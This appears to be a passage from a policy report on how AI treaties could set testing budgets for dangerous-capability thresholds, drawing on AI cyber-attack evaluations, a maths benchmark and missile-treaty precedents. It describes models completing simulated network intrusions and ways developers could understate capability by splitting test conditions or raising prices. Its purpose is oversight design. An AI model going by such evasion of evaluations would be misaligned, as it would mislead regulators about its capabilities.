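A failed attempt can also alert the company under attack, which may then close the hole before the next attempt. Suppose each attempt has a 3% chance of success and each failure has a 10% chance of getting the attacker shut out for good. Even with no limit on attempts, the attacker would succeed only about 24% of the time. But a criminal who doesn't care which company pays can move on to another target, so the number of attempts a rule allows should depend on whether the rule is meant to protect one particular target or everyone.

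### Whether three successes in ten cross a threshold

In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and the model was still making progress at that limit.

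Whether this crosses a threshold depends on how the drafters worded it:

- If the rule applies once a model "can complete" the attack, a single success is enough.
- If the model has to succeed in at least half of its attempts, 30% is too low.
- If the rule counts a task as solved when any of five attempts succeeds, a model with a 30% success rate would cross it 83% of the time.
- If it counts the average share of steps completed, the result is 69%.

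Chance also has a large effect on the results. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. AISI later tested a newer version of the same model, which completed the attack in six attempts out of ten. That improvement alone could be luck, since two equally good versions would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed a second simulated attack, called Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, so AISI has better grounds for thinking it is stronger.

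For a rule about catastrophic misuse, a model that succeeds in three of ten attempts should count as having the capability. An attacker can see whether the attack has worked, and someone with a 30% chance per attempt and five targets would probably get into at least one. Requiring 50% reliability makes more sense for a company that wants to hire out the model as a worker.

But this success is evidence only about networks like the simulated one, which had no active defenders and didn't penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it a way in, but says it can't be sure about well-defended ones. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) also argue in the RAND report *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that relevant tests probably need defenders who can detect and counter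 the attack. The three completions are therefore enough to show that the model crosses a threshold for attacks on weak networks, but not whether it crosses one for power grids.

Developers disagree about what such a result means in practice. GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview dangerous enough to start an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software, while sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 was on par with it on a range of hacking benchmarks and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe. The sceptics' point is fair, but safeguards may have helped prevent a catastrophe, so the lack of one doesn't prove that the capability was harmless.

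### A fixed run and an unrestricted one

Epoch AI published an unusually clean comparison in September. Its FrontierMath Erdős benchmark contains 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised and that were still unsolved in August 2026. The model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the proof, so successes are easy to recognise.

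In the fixed run, each model got one attempt per problem, with at most $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then tried Astra again with larger budgets and changes to the agent. Across all attempts, Astra solved five (7%). Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the total cost at over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the fixed run. If a rule had set its threshold at 5%, Astra would have been below it in the fixed run but above it across all attempts.

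| Problem | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

Astra did not have the same 3% chance of success on every problem. It solved two every time and failed all 172 attempts at 56 others. Every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, which suggests that the larger budget mattered at least as much as the extra attempts. But Astra tried most of the unsolved problems only about three times each, and three failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%.

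Epoch AI keeps 3% as Astra's official score because the other models didn't get the extra attempts. That is the right choice for ranking models, but there is less reason to ignore the other three solutions when judging whether a model is dangerous.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, more than the unrestricted attempts had, and many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release of over 700 proofs (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). This count includes solutions by anyone using any method, so it doesn't show that Astra could have found them. Still, the results of the unrestricted attempts, which cost 11 times as much as the fixed run, were a poor guide to how many problems someone would solve within two months.

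### Five ways to write the budget

An agreement can limit a test by tokens, money or time. It can instead match the limit to the resources of a named adversary, or require testers to continue until the score stops rising. These choices differ most in what happens as computing gets cheaper.

| Budget | Effect of falling prices | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The test gets cheaper but falls behind what users can afford | Developers count tokens differently |
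| Money | The same sum buys a harder test | Somebody has to set the price |
| Time | Little effect on one run, though more copies can work at once | The result depends on the speed of the hardware |
| A named adversary's means | Testers have to do more to match the adversary | The adversary may be able to make too many attempts to copy |
| Until the score levels off | Each run gets cheaper, but useful runs tend to get longer | The score may not level off |

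Two parties can easily check a token count once they agree on which tokens to include. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a budget of one million output tokens for each of four runs per problem, while AISI counts input, output and reasoning tokens together. Developers also define reasoning tokens and reused input differently. The number of tokens a run needs is also hard to predict. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) cites a finding that one run can use 30 times as many tokens as an identical one, so a limit based on the average would cut off some runs that would have succeeded. A shared total for all attempts would reduce this problem, because long runs could use the tokens that short ones left over.

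A budget in money comes closer than one in tokens to what an attacker has to decide, which is how much to spend. METR (2026) observes that comparing what agents and humans spend requires a common unit, such as dollars. As prices fall, a fixed sum buys more tokens without anyone amending the agreement. If the price halved every year, €1,000 would buy eight times as many tokens after three years. At 5.4 percentage points per doubling, a model that first scored 40% would then score about 56%. It would have crossed a 50% threshold with the same weights. That would be the right result, because attackers would have benefited from the same fall in price. To catch this, the rule would have to require old models to be retested.

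Prices can also distort the result. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices when Epoch AI ran its test, so the software calculated its costs at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates. Astra's real prices were about twice as high, and runs that appeared to cost $300 had really cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, therefore did not count a disproof of problem 1 that had really cost $405. At the assumed prices, Astra would have solved three problems instead of two. A developer could lower its model's score by charging more, and a secret government laboratory has no price list. An agreement would do better to use a reference price, perhaps based on the cost of renting the chips.

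A rule could also define the threshold by cost. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. A model would cross the threshold when its cost per success fell below a stated sum. This seems useful for crimes that attackers repeat many times. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) similarly argues that capability at a cost limit is more informative than peak capability, but it focuses on the daily work of security teams, and a government that fears one catastrophic attack should worry about peak capability.

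AISI and Irregular also suggest choosing the test budget with the lowest cost per success. This could lead testers to stop too early. If every run in AISI's hypothetical case used its full budget, a success would take an average of 40 million tokens with the 2-million-token limit and 167 million with the 50-million-token limit. Testers who compared these two budgets would choose the smaller one and report a 5% success rate, though the model could reach 30% with the larger one.

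**Time.** A limit in hours is easy to understand, and time matters in a real attack because defenders may respond. But a developer could make its model look weaker by running it on slow servers, and an attacker can do more in the same time by running a hundred copies at once. Time is also a poor substitute for tokens. *DecompGym* (2026), which tests agents on designing algorithms, compared 11 models by average time and average tokens per problem and found a rank correlation of only 0.47. A time limit works best as a backstop to keep a test from running forever.

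Naming the adversary is the best way to decide how large an attack budget a rule should cover. The criminal group in the European code has up to €1 million. At AISI's average of about $10 a run, and treating a euro as a dollar, that would buy around 100,000 attempts. A success rate of one in 100,000 would give the group a 63% chance of at least one success. To rule out a rate that high at 95% confidence, testers would need about 300,000 straight failures on a single task, which would cost about $3 million. Testers can't simply repeat what the adversary might do, so they have to estimate its chance of success from a smaller test.

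An adversary can also use inference compute to make up for a weaker model. According to MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes roughly 25 times as much inference compute. Someone who can't get the largest model may therefore use much more compute to run a smaller one, and a test that allows small models only a little inference compute would miss this.

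A test could allow more computing power until the score levels off. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would find by checking whether more computing power has stopped extending what a model can do. A rule like this adjusts the budget to each model and over time, which matters because MIRI finds that the largest useful token budget has been growing.

Drafters would have to define "levels off". McFadyen and colleagues call the remaining growth weak if the last doubling of the budget implies a gain of less than one point per tenfold increase, which means the doubling itself may add no more than about 0.3 points. In a test with 500 runs, each run is worth 0.2 points, so the score would still count as level if the doubling produced one more success, but not if it produced two. They use this definition only to describe their curves, and a treaty would need one less sensitive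 to luck. A score can also level off because of a fault in the test setup, such as a scaffold that loses track of the work. On hacking tasks, testers following the rule might never be able to stop, because all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

### A combined clause, and what would settle the choice

These budgets can work together. A clause might read (the figures are invented):

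> The tester doubles the token budget until a doubling adds less than one point to the score, or until the test has cost €500,000 at the reference price. If the test reaches the €500,000 limit first, the tester adds the gain from the last doubling to the score once for each further doubling that the adversary in Annex D could afford.

Suppose a model scores 44% when the testing budget runs out, and the last doubling of spending added three points. If the adversary could afford four more doublings, and each also added three points, the adjusted score is 56% and the model crosses a 50% threshold. The developer could contest this by paying for a longer test.

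The adjustment's weak point is its assumption that each further doubling adds as much as the last one did. This held roughly for AISI's hacking tasks within the budgets it tried, but *When Agents Slow Down* suggests that gains from longer runs eventually shrink, which would make the adjustment too severe. Jorgensen and colleagues offer some hope of doing better. They could tell successive generations of models apart with twenty runs cut off at 1 million tokens, whereas the full evaluation needed five runs on each of 107 tasks at 50 million tokens each. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a model would solve at a high budget.

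Researchers could compare the forms of budget on past models. They would give perhaps ten models a very large budget, such as a billion tokens per run, on a private set of hacking tasks, and treat the results as the best available estimate of what a rich user could do. They would then work out the result each form of clause would have given, using only the shorter tests that evaluators could afford when each model came out. The best form would come closest to the large-budget results without costing too much, and it would be especially important that it produced few large underestimates. If short runs predicted long ones well, a fixed token budget with an adjustment would probably be enough. If they didn't, the parties would have to pay for long runs on the hardest tasks.

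The researchers should repeat this for biology, where the answer may be quite different. AISI's tool optstop could reduce the computing power needed for the repeats. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes the tool as running where uncertainty is high and stopping where estimates are precise or stable enough. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at a 2026 machine-learning conference, Noam Brown proposes that evaluators report performance as a curve against computing power and that developers' preparedness frameworks allow for realistic high-compute use. Publishing the curves would be an easy first step, and would let the parties see how much the choice of budget matters before they agree on one.

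Governments have to decide which adversary's budget a test should match, since no experiment can settle that question. A state that worries about criminals might accept a limit of €1 million, while one that worries about a rival's intelligence service would want a limit hundreds of times higher. The curve of score against budget would show how much this choice matters. If the score hardly changes between the two limits, governments can choose either one, but if it rises from 30% to 70%, their choice of adversary determines whether the model crosses the threshold.

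## What missile treaties did about tested and achievable range

Arms control negotiators have faced a similar problem with missiles. A missile that has flown 400 km in tests might reach 550 km with a lighter warhead or more fuel, so a treaty that bans missiles above a certain range has to specify which distance counts. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. It used both tested and achievable range.

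Article VII(4) of the *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, in the text given by the Arms Control Association, defines range differently for ballistic and cruise missiles. The range of a ballistic missile, which follows an arc for most of its flight, is "the maximum range to which it has been tested". The range of a cruise missile, which flies on wings like an aircraft, is the distance it could cover "in its standard design mode flying until fuel exhaustion".

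Suppose a ballistic missile and a cruise missile have each flown 450 km in their longest test, but each could reach 700 km. The treaty permits the ballistic missile and bans the cruise missile.

The ballistic rule counts demonstrated capability. The cruise rule refers to a missile's "standard design mode", which the treaty's list of definitions doesn't explain but which appears to exclude a missile fitted with a larger fuel tank. On that reading, the rule is closer to counting reasonably elicitable capability than possible capability. Reasonably elicitable capability here means how far the missile would fly in a competent test of its existing design.

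### Why the two kinds of missile got different rules

The treaty gives no reasons. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) points out that ballistic missiles fly on a predictable path, which makes their range much easier to measure. Cruise missiles can turn in flight and land well short of their maximum distance, and their range also depends on altitude and route. An observer who saw one flight would probably not be able to estimate the maximum from it, and might also need to know the missile's weight and fuel capacity. A tested-range rule for cruise missiles would therefore have been easy to evade.

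A ballistic missile can also fall short of its maximum range in a test if it carries a heavy payload, burns only part of its fuel or flies unusually high or low. The negotiators may have accepted this because an army is unlikely to rely on a nuclear missile at a distance it has never flown, and because the other side could watch flight tests with satellites and other sensors. That would explain why they trusted tested range for one kind of missile and not the other, but it is an inference.

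The tested-range rule also had a loophole. A ballistic missile that had flown more than 5,500 km even once counted as intercontinental, so the INF ban no longer applied to it. The chief American negotiator, Maynard Glitman, confirmed this to the Senate in 1988. The State Department later added an exception for a missile that made its long flight in a different configuration, for instance with one warhead instead of several, but didn't say whether the Soviet Union agreed.

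The question came up again with Russia's RS-26. According to the Congressional Research Service, the missile flew about 5,800 km in May 2012 and 2,050 km in two later tests. Some analysts suspected that Russia intended it for targets at intermediate range. The last flight carried a new payload that may have had several warheads, so even with a rule based on tests, people still disagreed about which configuration counted.

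### The Oka, which the treaty listed by name

Article VII(4) applied only to missiles that the treaty didn't name. Article III listed the existing missiles that both countries had to destroy, whatever their range. One was a new Soviet ballistic missile, the Oka, which NATO called the SS-23.

Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, give the Oka missile's tested range as 400 km. According to NTI, the Soviet view was that the Oka had never flown 500 km in a test. Under the rule for unlisted ballistic missiles, it would have stayed outside the treaty. The Federation of American Scientists gives its range as 310 miles, or about 499 km, just under the 500 km limit. Chekov (2024), in *Five Years without the INF Treaty*, accepts 400 km as the declared maximum but adds that upgrades could have increased it.

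When they met in April 1987, George Shultz, the American secretary of state, pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, to include the Oka missile in the INF Treaty. Shultz said that if the Soviet Union didn't count the Oka as having a range of more than 500 km, the United States would have to deploy similar missiles in Europe. Gorbachev agreed to include it. His chief military negotiator, Marshal Akhromeyev, joined the meeting only after that discussion. The defence minister called the concession a "state crime". The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) records that the Soviet Union had to destroy 239 of the missiles.

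Both governments were willing to use tested range for future ballistic missiles, but the United States would not accept that measure for the Oka, which it was already worried about. Listing the missile by name let them sign without agreeing on its range.

The disagreement continued afterwards. Chekov reports that the Americans took the listing as an admission that the Oka could fly more than 500 km. Some Russian experts saw it as part of a bargain in which the United States would give up certain new missiles. In May 1989 Gorbachev complained that Washington was still planning a missile with a range of 450 km. An American diplomat replied that the United States had agreed only to forgo missiles with the Oka's range, which she put at more than 500 km.

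The Soviet military estimated the range of an American missile, the Pershing II, at 2,500 km, enough to reach Moscow from West Germany. In the early 1980s the United States disclosed a range of 1,800 km, which was not enough, and documents declassified later support that figure. But according to a journalist whom Chekov cites, Soviet diplomats in Washington never believed it. A rival's estimate of possible capability can therefore be much too high, and publishing the real figure may not correct it. The treaty also listed the Pershing II by name.

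### The 9M729, which Russia said flew less than 480 km

In the dispute that helped end the treaty, the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a banned range, and in 2017 it identified the missile as the 9M729. Russia then acknowledged that the missile existed but denied that it could fly that far. In November 2018 Sergey Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said that Russia had launched it to its maximum range on 18 September 2017 and that it had flown less than 480 km.

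Even if Ryabkov's figure for that flight was accurate, it could not settle the question. The cruise rule defined range as how far the missile could fly before its fuel ran out, and a 480 km flight shows only that it could fly at least that far. Russia would have had to show that the missile started with full tanks and used up its fuel.

The American case rested on two sets of tests. The treaty let each country test sea- and air-launched cruise missiles from fixed ground launchers built only for testing. Daniel Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said in 2018 that Russia had first flown the 9M729 "well over" 500 km from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 km from a mobile one. Each test could look lawful by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile with a banned range.

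Outsiders can't check the accusation from what the United States has published. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States said it had given Russia the test coordinates and the names of companies that built the missile, but little is publicly known about the missile's characteristics or the tests that led to the accusation. American officials knew in 2008 that Russia was testing a cruise missile, but they learned only later in the test series that it was ground-launched.

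Russia displayed the canister of its 9M729 missile in January 2019. Russia said that the 9M729 was slightly longer than the 9M728, a similar permitted missile, because it had a larger warhead and guidance system, and that the extra length didn't add range. American and NATO officials stayed away, and the Americans argued that a canister on display could not show how far the missile flew. Russia had also offered to demonstrate that the missile could not reach a banned range if the United States gave a similar demonstration of its missile launchers in Romania. The United States insisted that Russia destroy the 9M729, and withdrew from the treaty on 2 August 2019.

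Coats's account is plausible because it is specific and fits the treaty's testing exception, but it is still one government's account of its own intelligence. The achievable-range rule was right for a cruise missile, but it didn't give the two countries a way to agree on how far a missile could fly.

The same trick would work with AI tests. Suppose a developer tests the model from the hacking example with tools but no fine-tuning, and it scores 48%. The developer then fine-tunes the model but tests it without tools, and it scores 45%. Both scores are under the 50% threshold, but the model would score 61% with both tools and fine-tuning. An agreement should therefore let inspectors combine any conditions that the developer has used separately.

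### An export rule that ignores operating limits

The Missile Technology Control Regime, begun in 1987, is an informal arrangement among countries that export missile technology. Its strictest controls cover rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. Its technical annex defines range as the maximum distance a system can travel with full tanks, based on its design. Governments must assume the most favourable path for a rocket, and a one-way trip at the most efficient speed and height for a drone. They must ignore external constraints, such as operating restrictions or the reach of a drone's radio control link.

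Under the regime, governments are also supposed to consider that a rocket can fly farther with a lighter payload. Suppose a manufacturer offers a rocket that carries 800 kg for 280 km, which is short of the 300 km line. If it could carry 500 kg for 300 km, the strictest controls would apply, whatever range the manufacturer quoted for the heavier load.

Much of this applies to AI models. Refusals, rate limits and terms of service are operating restrictions, so a rule modelled on the export regime would judge a model by what it can do without them. The European Commission similarly declines to count safeguards as evidence against systemic risk. The closest equivalent to trading payload for range may be trading model size for inference compute, and a rule could require developers to test for that trade.

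Engineers can estimate a rocket's maximum range from its mass, engines and fuel, and other engineers can check the calculation. But nobody can calculate the highest hacking score a model could reach from its weights. An AI rule that copied the treaty definition would be clear about what to measure, but the result would still depend on testers' effort.

### Iraq's 150 km limit

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 prohibited Iraq from having ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 km. UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and examined a newer missile, the Al-Samoud 2. Iraq itself declared that the missile had flown as far as 183 km in tests, 22% over the limit.

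Those flights would seem enough to show a violation under a tested-range rule. Iraqi officials objected that the missiles had flown too far because they lacked the weight of a guidance system and warhead, and that the finished weapon would stay within 150 km. An AI developer would be making the same argument if it said the version tested was not the one it would release. The inspectors gave Iraq's data to a panel of missile experts, who concluded in February 2003 that both declared versions could exceed the limit. The inspectors then ordered Iraq to destroy the missiles, and it destroyed about 70 before they left on the eve of the war.

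The inspectors had the test results but sensibly still asked what the design could do, because the objection was about the configuration. An AI panel could handle a similar objection by testing the configuration the developer says it will release. But the panel would find it harder to reach a conclusion both sides accepted, because its members couldn't rely on well-understood physics.

In 1994 inspectors had also told Iraq to keep the diameter of its missiles below 600 mm, presumably because a wider missile can hold more fuel. The Al-Samoud 2 measured 760 mm. Diameter is easy to check with a tape measure and doesn't depend on how anyone conducts a flight test, so the limit served much the same purpose as a limit on training compute. But Iraq had lost a war and was under Security Council orders. Two rival AI powers probably would not accept such limits from each other's inspectors.

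### Counting warheads that nobody has tested

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, limited the number of nuclear warheads on long-range weapons. A country could choose how many warheads to put on a missile, so one able to carry eight might fly tests with only three. For a new type of missile, the warhead count under Article III started from the largest number of re-entry vehicles (the parts that carry warheads back through the atmosphere) that the missile had carried in a flight test.

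The treaty then set a minimum warhead count for new missiles with one re-entry vehicle or with a multiple-warhead front section of an existing design. The minimum was 40% of the missile's throw-weight (roughly the useful load it can carry) divided by the weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle tested on that type, rounded down to a whole number.

Suppose a missile has a throw-weight of 1,200 kg and its lightest tested re-entry vehicle weighs 100 kg. Forty percent of the throw-weight is 480 kg, and 480 divided by 100 is 4.8, so the minimum is four warheads:

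| Largest number tested | Number the treaty counts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 |

A country therefore gained little by testing with one warhead and planning to add more later. But it could lower the minimum warhead count by testing only heavy re-entry vehicles. If the lightest one tested weighed 200 kg, the minimum would fall to two.

An AI agreement could use a similar minimum. It might count the higher of the model's tested score and 80% of the score that thorough testing has found for comparable models. If comparable models reached 65%, the minimum would be 52%, and a model whose developer reported 35% would still be over a 50% threshold. The difficulty is deciding which models are comparable. Missiles can be compared by throw-weight, which is a physical quantity, but two models with the same training compute may differ greatly at hacking. The developer of a model trained mostly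 on translations should be able to contest the model's minimum.

START I also had a rebuttable presumption for bombers. Under the treaty's definitions, which FAS reproduces, a bomber is heavy if it can fly more than 8,000 km or carries long-range nuclear cruise missiles. A bomber type with an "integrated platform area", a measure of size, above 310 square metres counted as heavy even if its owner hadn't declared it so. The owner could rebut this by providing information that the bomber type met neither condition, but had to satisfy the other country. Under the AI Act, the developer has to persuade the European Commission. A treaty between rivals might have no such authority to decide, and the other government could refuse to be satisfied.

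### Where the comparison fails

A cruise missile's fuel tank physically limits its range, but a token budget can always be larger, so "until fuel exhaustion" has no exact equivalent for AI. The closest is probably "until the score levels off", but scores in AISI's hacking tests never did.

START I offers some help because its negotiators also had to limit something that users could extend. Bombers can fly much farther by refuelling in the air, and both countries knew this, but the treaty defined an aircraft's range without refuelling. The definition assumes a 7,500 kg load, full internal and external tanks, the most fuel-efficient flight, and no more than 5% of the fuel left after landing. It therefore measures the aircraft's best performance under fixed conditions. An AI agreement could fix a token budget in the same way. But the treaty used its 8,000 km line to classify bombers, not to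 estimate the farthest they could attack. Leaving out an easy way to improve performance is harder to justify if a threshold is meant to mark a dangerous level.

Upgrading a missile, as the Soviet Union might have done with the Oka, takes engineers, parts and usually new flight tests. Under START I, a missile counted as a new type if it differed physically from existing ones, for example by 10% in launch weight or 5% in first-stage diameter. By contrast, outsiders can raise an AI model's score with a better prompt or a new scaffold without changing its weights, so an inspector who compared the model before and after would find no difference. Such improvements can make an earlier score too low within months, while an estimate of a missile's range can stay valid for years.

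The reasons for trusting tested range also mostly don't apply to AI. A missile test is large enough that a rival may be able to observe it, but a developer can run an AI test privately on its own servers. An army has good reason to test a missile before relying on it. But a hacker can try an untested method on a real target and move on if it fails, so an AI capability can be useful to an attacker before anyone has demonstrated it.

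### What each view can claim as precedent

Arms control doesn't consistently favour demonstrated or possible capability. Each of the five views has at least one missile or bomber rule on its side, with a weakness in the comparison:

| View | Precedent | Main weakness of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test | INF rule for ballistic missiles | Rivals can't watch AI tests as they watch flight tests |
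| Reasonable effort | INF rule for cruise missiles; START I's definition of aircraft range | A model has no fuel tank or agreed "standard design mode" |
| Worst-case testing | The export regime's definition of range | Engineers can calculate a rocket's range but not a model's best score |
| Safety margin | START I's 40% rule | Throw-weight says more about a missile than similar models say about a new one |
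| Presumption from training compute | START I's rule for large bombers | Better training methods keep changing what a given amount of compute can achieve |

The safety margin has the loosest match among the treaty rules. The 40% rule corrects for weak testing by raising the figure that is compared with the treaty's limit, but it doesn't lower the limit itself. The Iraqi diameter limit is arguably closer, since it left room for error by restricting a missile's design before anyone measured its range.

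The presumption from training compute has the closest treaty parallel in form, because the bomber rule also treats size as evidence of capability and lets the owner disprove it. The cruise missile rule is the better guide to what a threshold should count, because a tester can easily get less than full performance from either a cruise missile or an AI model, and an observer may not notice. A treaty that borrowed this rule would have to state a testing budget in place of the missile's fuel limit and define an AI equivalent of "standard design mode", a term the INF Treaty left unexplained.

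The Oka suggests another option, which doesn't depend on any of the five views. Governments could list particular models in an agreement and attach duties to them without deciding how capable the models are. This would work only for models that already exist and that each government knows about. The drafters should also state whether listing a model concedes anything about its capability, so that nobody can later cite the list as an admission.

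## How a treaty could keep its testing protocol current

A treaty's testing protocol would need regular changes because tests of AI models go out of date quickly. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version and Epoch AI declared the set saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Once nearly every strong model passes a test, evaluators can no longer use it to tell which of them is more capable.

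A test can also become unreliable while models are still failing it. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had checks that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. The faulty checks make scores too low and the exposure in training makes them too high, so moving the pass mark could not correct the results.

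Amending a treaty usually takes years, because governments have to ratify the new text. Many treaties therefore put technical details in an annex that the parties can change by a simpler procedure. These procedures differ in who can propose a change, who can block it, how long it takes and whether it binds a government that voted against it.

### Twenty months to list a nerve agent

The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex listing the chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors check. Under *Article XV Amendments*, the convention's amendment clause, any member government can propose a change to the list. The director-general of the OPCW, the organisation that runs the convention, has 60 days to evaluate the proposal. The Executive Council, a smaller group of member governments, has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the council recommends the change and no government objects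 within another 90 days, the change is approved. The change takes effect for every member 180 days after the director-general announces the approval.

A change made this way takes about a year. If one government objects, the decision goes to the next meeting of all the members, which can decide by a two-thirds majority if it fails to reach a consensus. One government can delay a change but can't stop it, and the change binds that government too. An ordinary amendment to the convention is much harder to pass, because a single vote against it defeats it and every government that voted for it must also ratify it.

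The list stayed the same from 1997 until 2020. In March 2018 someone used a Novichok, a type of nerve agent not on the list, to poison a former Russian spy and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. As Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, recounts, Russia suggested in April that the OPCW's staff draft a change to the list. But only a member government could formally propose one, and none did so for another six months. The later steps appear in Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023) and OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019):

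| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose adding two families of chemicals |
| 14 December 2018 | The director-general evaluates the proposal |
| 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council recommends it |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects |
| 27 November 2019 | The meeting of all members adopts the change |
| 10 December 2019 | The director-general notifies governments |
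| 7 June 2020 | The change takes effect |

The process took 600 days. Without Russia's objection, the change could have taken effect around mid-October 2019, almost eight months earlier. But the delay produced a compromise. The Council had rejected Russia's own proposed additions, largely because one group of chemicals didn't meet the criteria. Russia dropped that group, and the members adopted both proposals by consensus.

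The two proposals also differed in breadth. By Kelle's account, the joint proposal covered an estimated 300 billion possible chemical structures, while Russia's entries for the same two families covered seven. Russia objected that the broad version might include substances of low toxicity. Drafters of an AI annex would face a similar choice between naming one version of one scaffold and requiring "any scaffold that the developer documents for its customers". The broad wording would need fewer updates, but testers would disagree more often about what it included.

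Even the broad wording didn't cover every related agent. In August 2020, soon after the change took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with one that combined features of several newly listed chemicals but was not itself on the list.

### Ozone limits and ship safety

The 1987 *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* has a simplified procedure called an adjustment. The secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before the parties meet. If the parties can't reach a consensus, they can adopt the proposal by a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. The adjustment normally takes effect six months after the parties receive notice of it and binds all of them, including those that voted against it.

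Parties have used adjustments to change the limits themselves. The *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* lowered the cap on consumption of hydrochlorofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants and solvents, by cutting a percentage in its formula from 3.1 to 2.8. The parties adopted this change on 7 December 1995, and it took effect on 5 August 1996 (United Nations, *Adoption of Adjustments*, 1996). But adding a new substance requires an amendment, which binds only the governments that ratify it.

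An AI treaty could make the same distinction. A majority vote could be enough to make the hacking test harder, but governments would have to ratify any new threshold, such as one for automated AI research.

Shipping treaties use tacit acceptance, which treats silence as consent. Under the *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (SOLAS, 1974), a member government can propose a change to most of the technical annex, and a committee adopts it by a two-thirds vote. The change then counts as accepted after a set period, normally two years and never less than one, unless enough governments object. According to South Africa's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951*, which reproduces the convention, blocking a change takes objections from more than a third of the governments, or from governments whose merchant fleets together make up at least half of the world's tonnage. An accepted change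 takes effect six months later, except for governments that objected.

Requiring each government to accept a change explicitly can be much slower. The *1971 Amendments to the International Convention on Load Lines, 1966*, which concern how heavily a ship may be loaded, went to governments for acceptance in June 1972. A legal database lists them as "Not yet in force".

Under SOLAS, most changes to the rules on ship structure also apply only to ships whose construction begins after the change takes effect. Developers would probably ask for the same exemption for existing models. As with a newly published scaffold, a treaty could waive penalties for the past but should still require safeguards from then on.

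### Commissions of two governments

Nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow leave such matters to joint commissions. Under the INF Treaty, either government could call a meeting of the Special Verification Commission to discuss compliance or agree on measures to make the treaty work better. New START has a Bilateral Consultative Commission. Either government can block a decision, and there is no deadline for reaching one.

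These commissions can deal with technical matters. In February 2012 the two delegations signed the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 2* (2012), on how much data from missile test flights each country would provide. An earlier commission, under START I, added an annex to one of that treaty's protocols. But the INF commission couldn't resolve the dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile, because each government could maintain its position.

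The two governments can use New START's commission to change the treaty's protocol and annexes only if the change does not affect "substantive rights or obligations". Any other change needs an ordinary amendment, which both countries have to ratify.

### How well these procedures would suit AI

The main differences are these:

| Procedure | Who can propose | Who can block | Time from proposal | Does it bind a dissenter? |
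|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons list | Any member | More than a third of those voting, if anyone objects | About 12 months, or 20 in the Novichok case | Yes |
| Montreal adjustment | Any party | More than a third of those voting, or half of either group | At least 12 months | Yes |
| SOLAS annex | Any member | More than a third of members, or those with half the tonnage | About 24 months or more | No |
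| INF and New START commissions | Either government | Either government | No set time | Neither can be outvoted |

If time horizons double every four months, as in the earlier safety-margin example, they grow eightfold in 12 months, about 30-fold in 20 and 64-fold in 24. The first three procedures are therefore too slow for routine updates to an AI test. A two-government commission could act within weeks, but only if both governments wanted the change.

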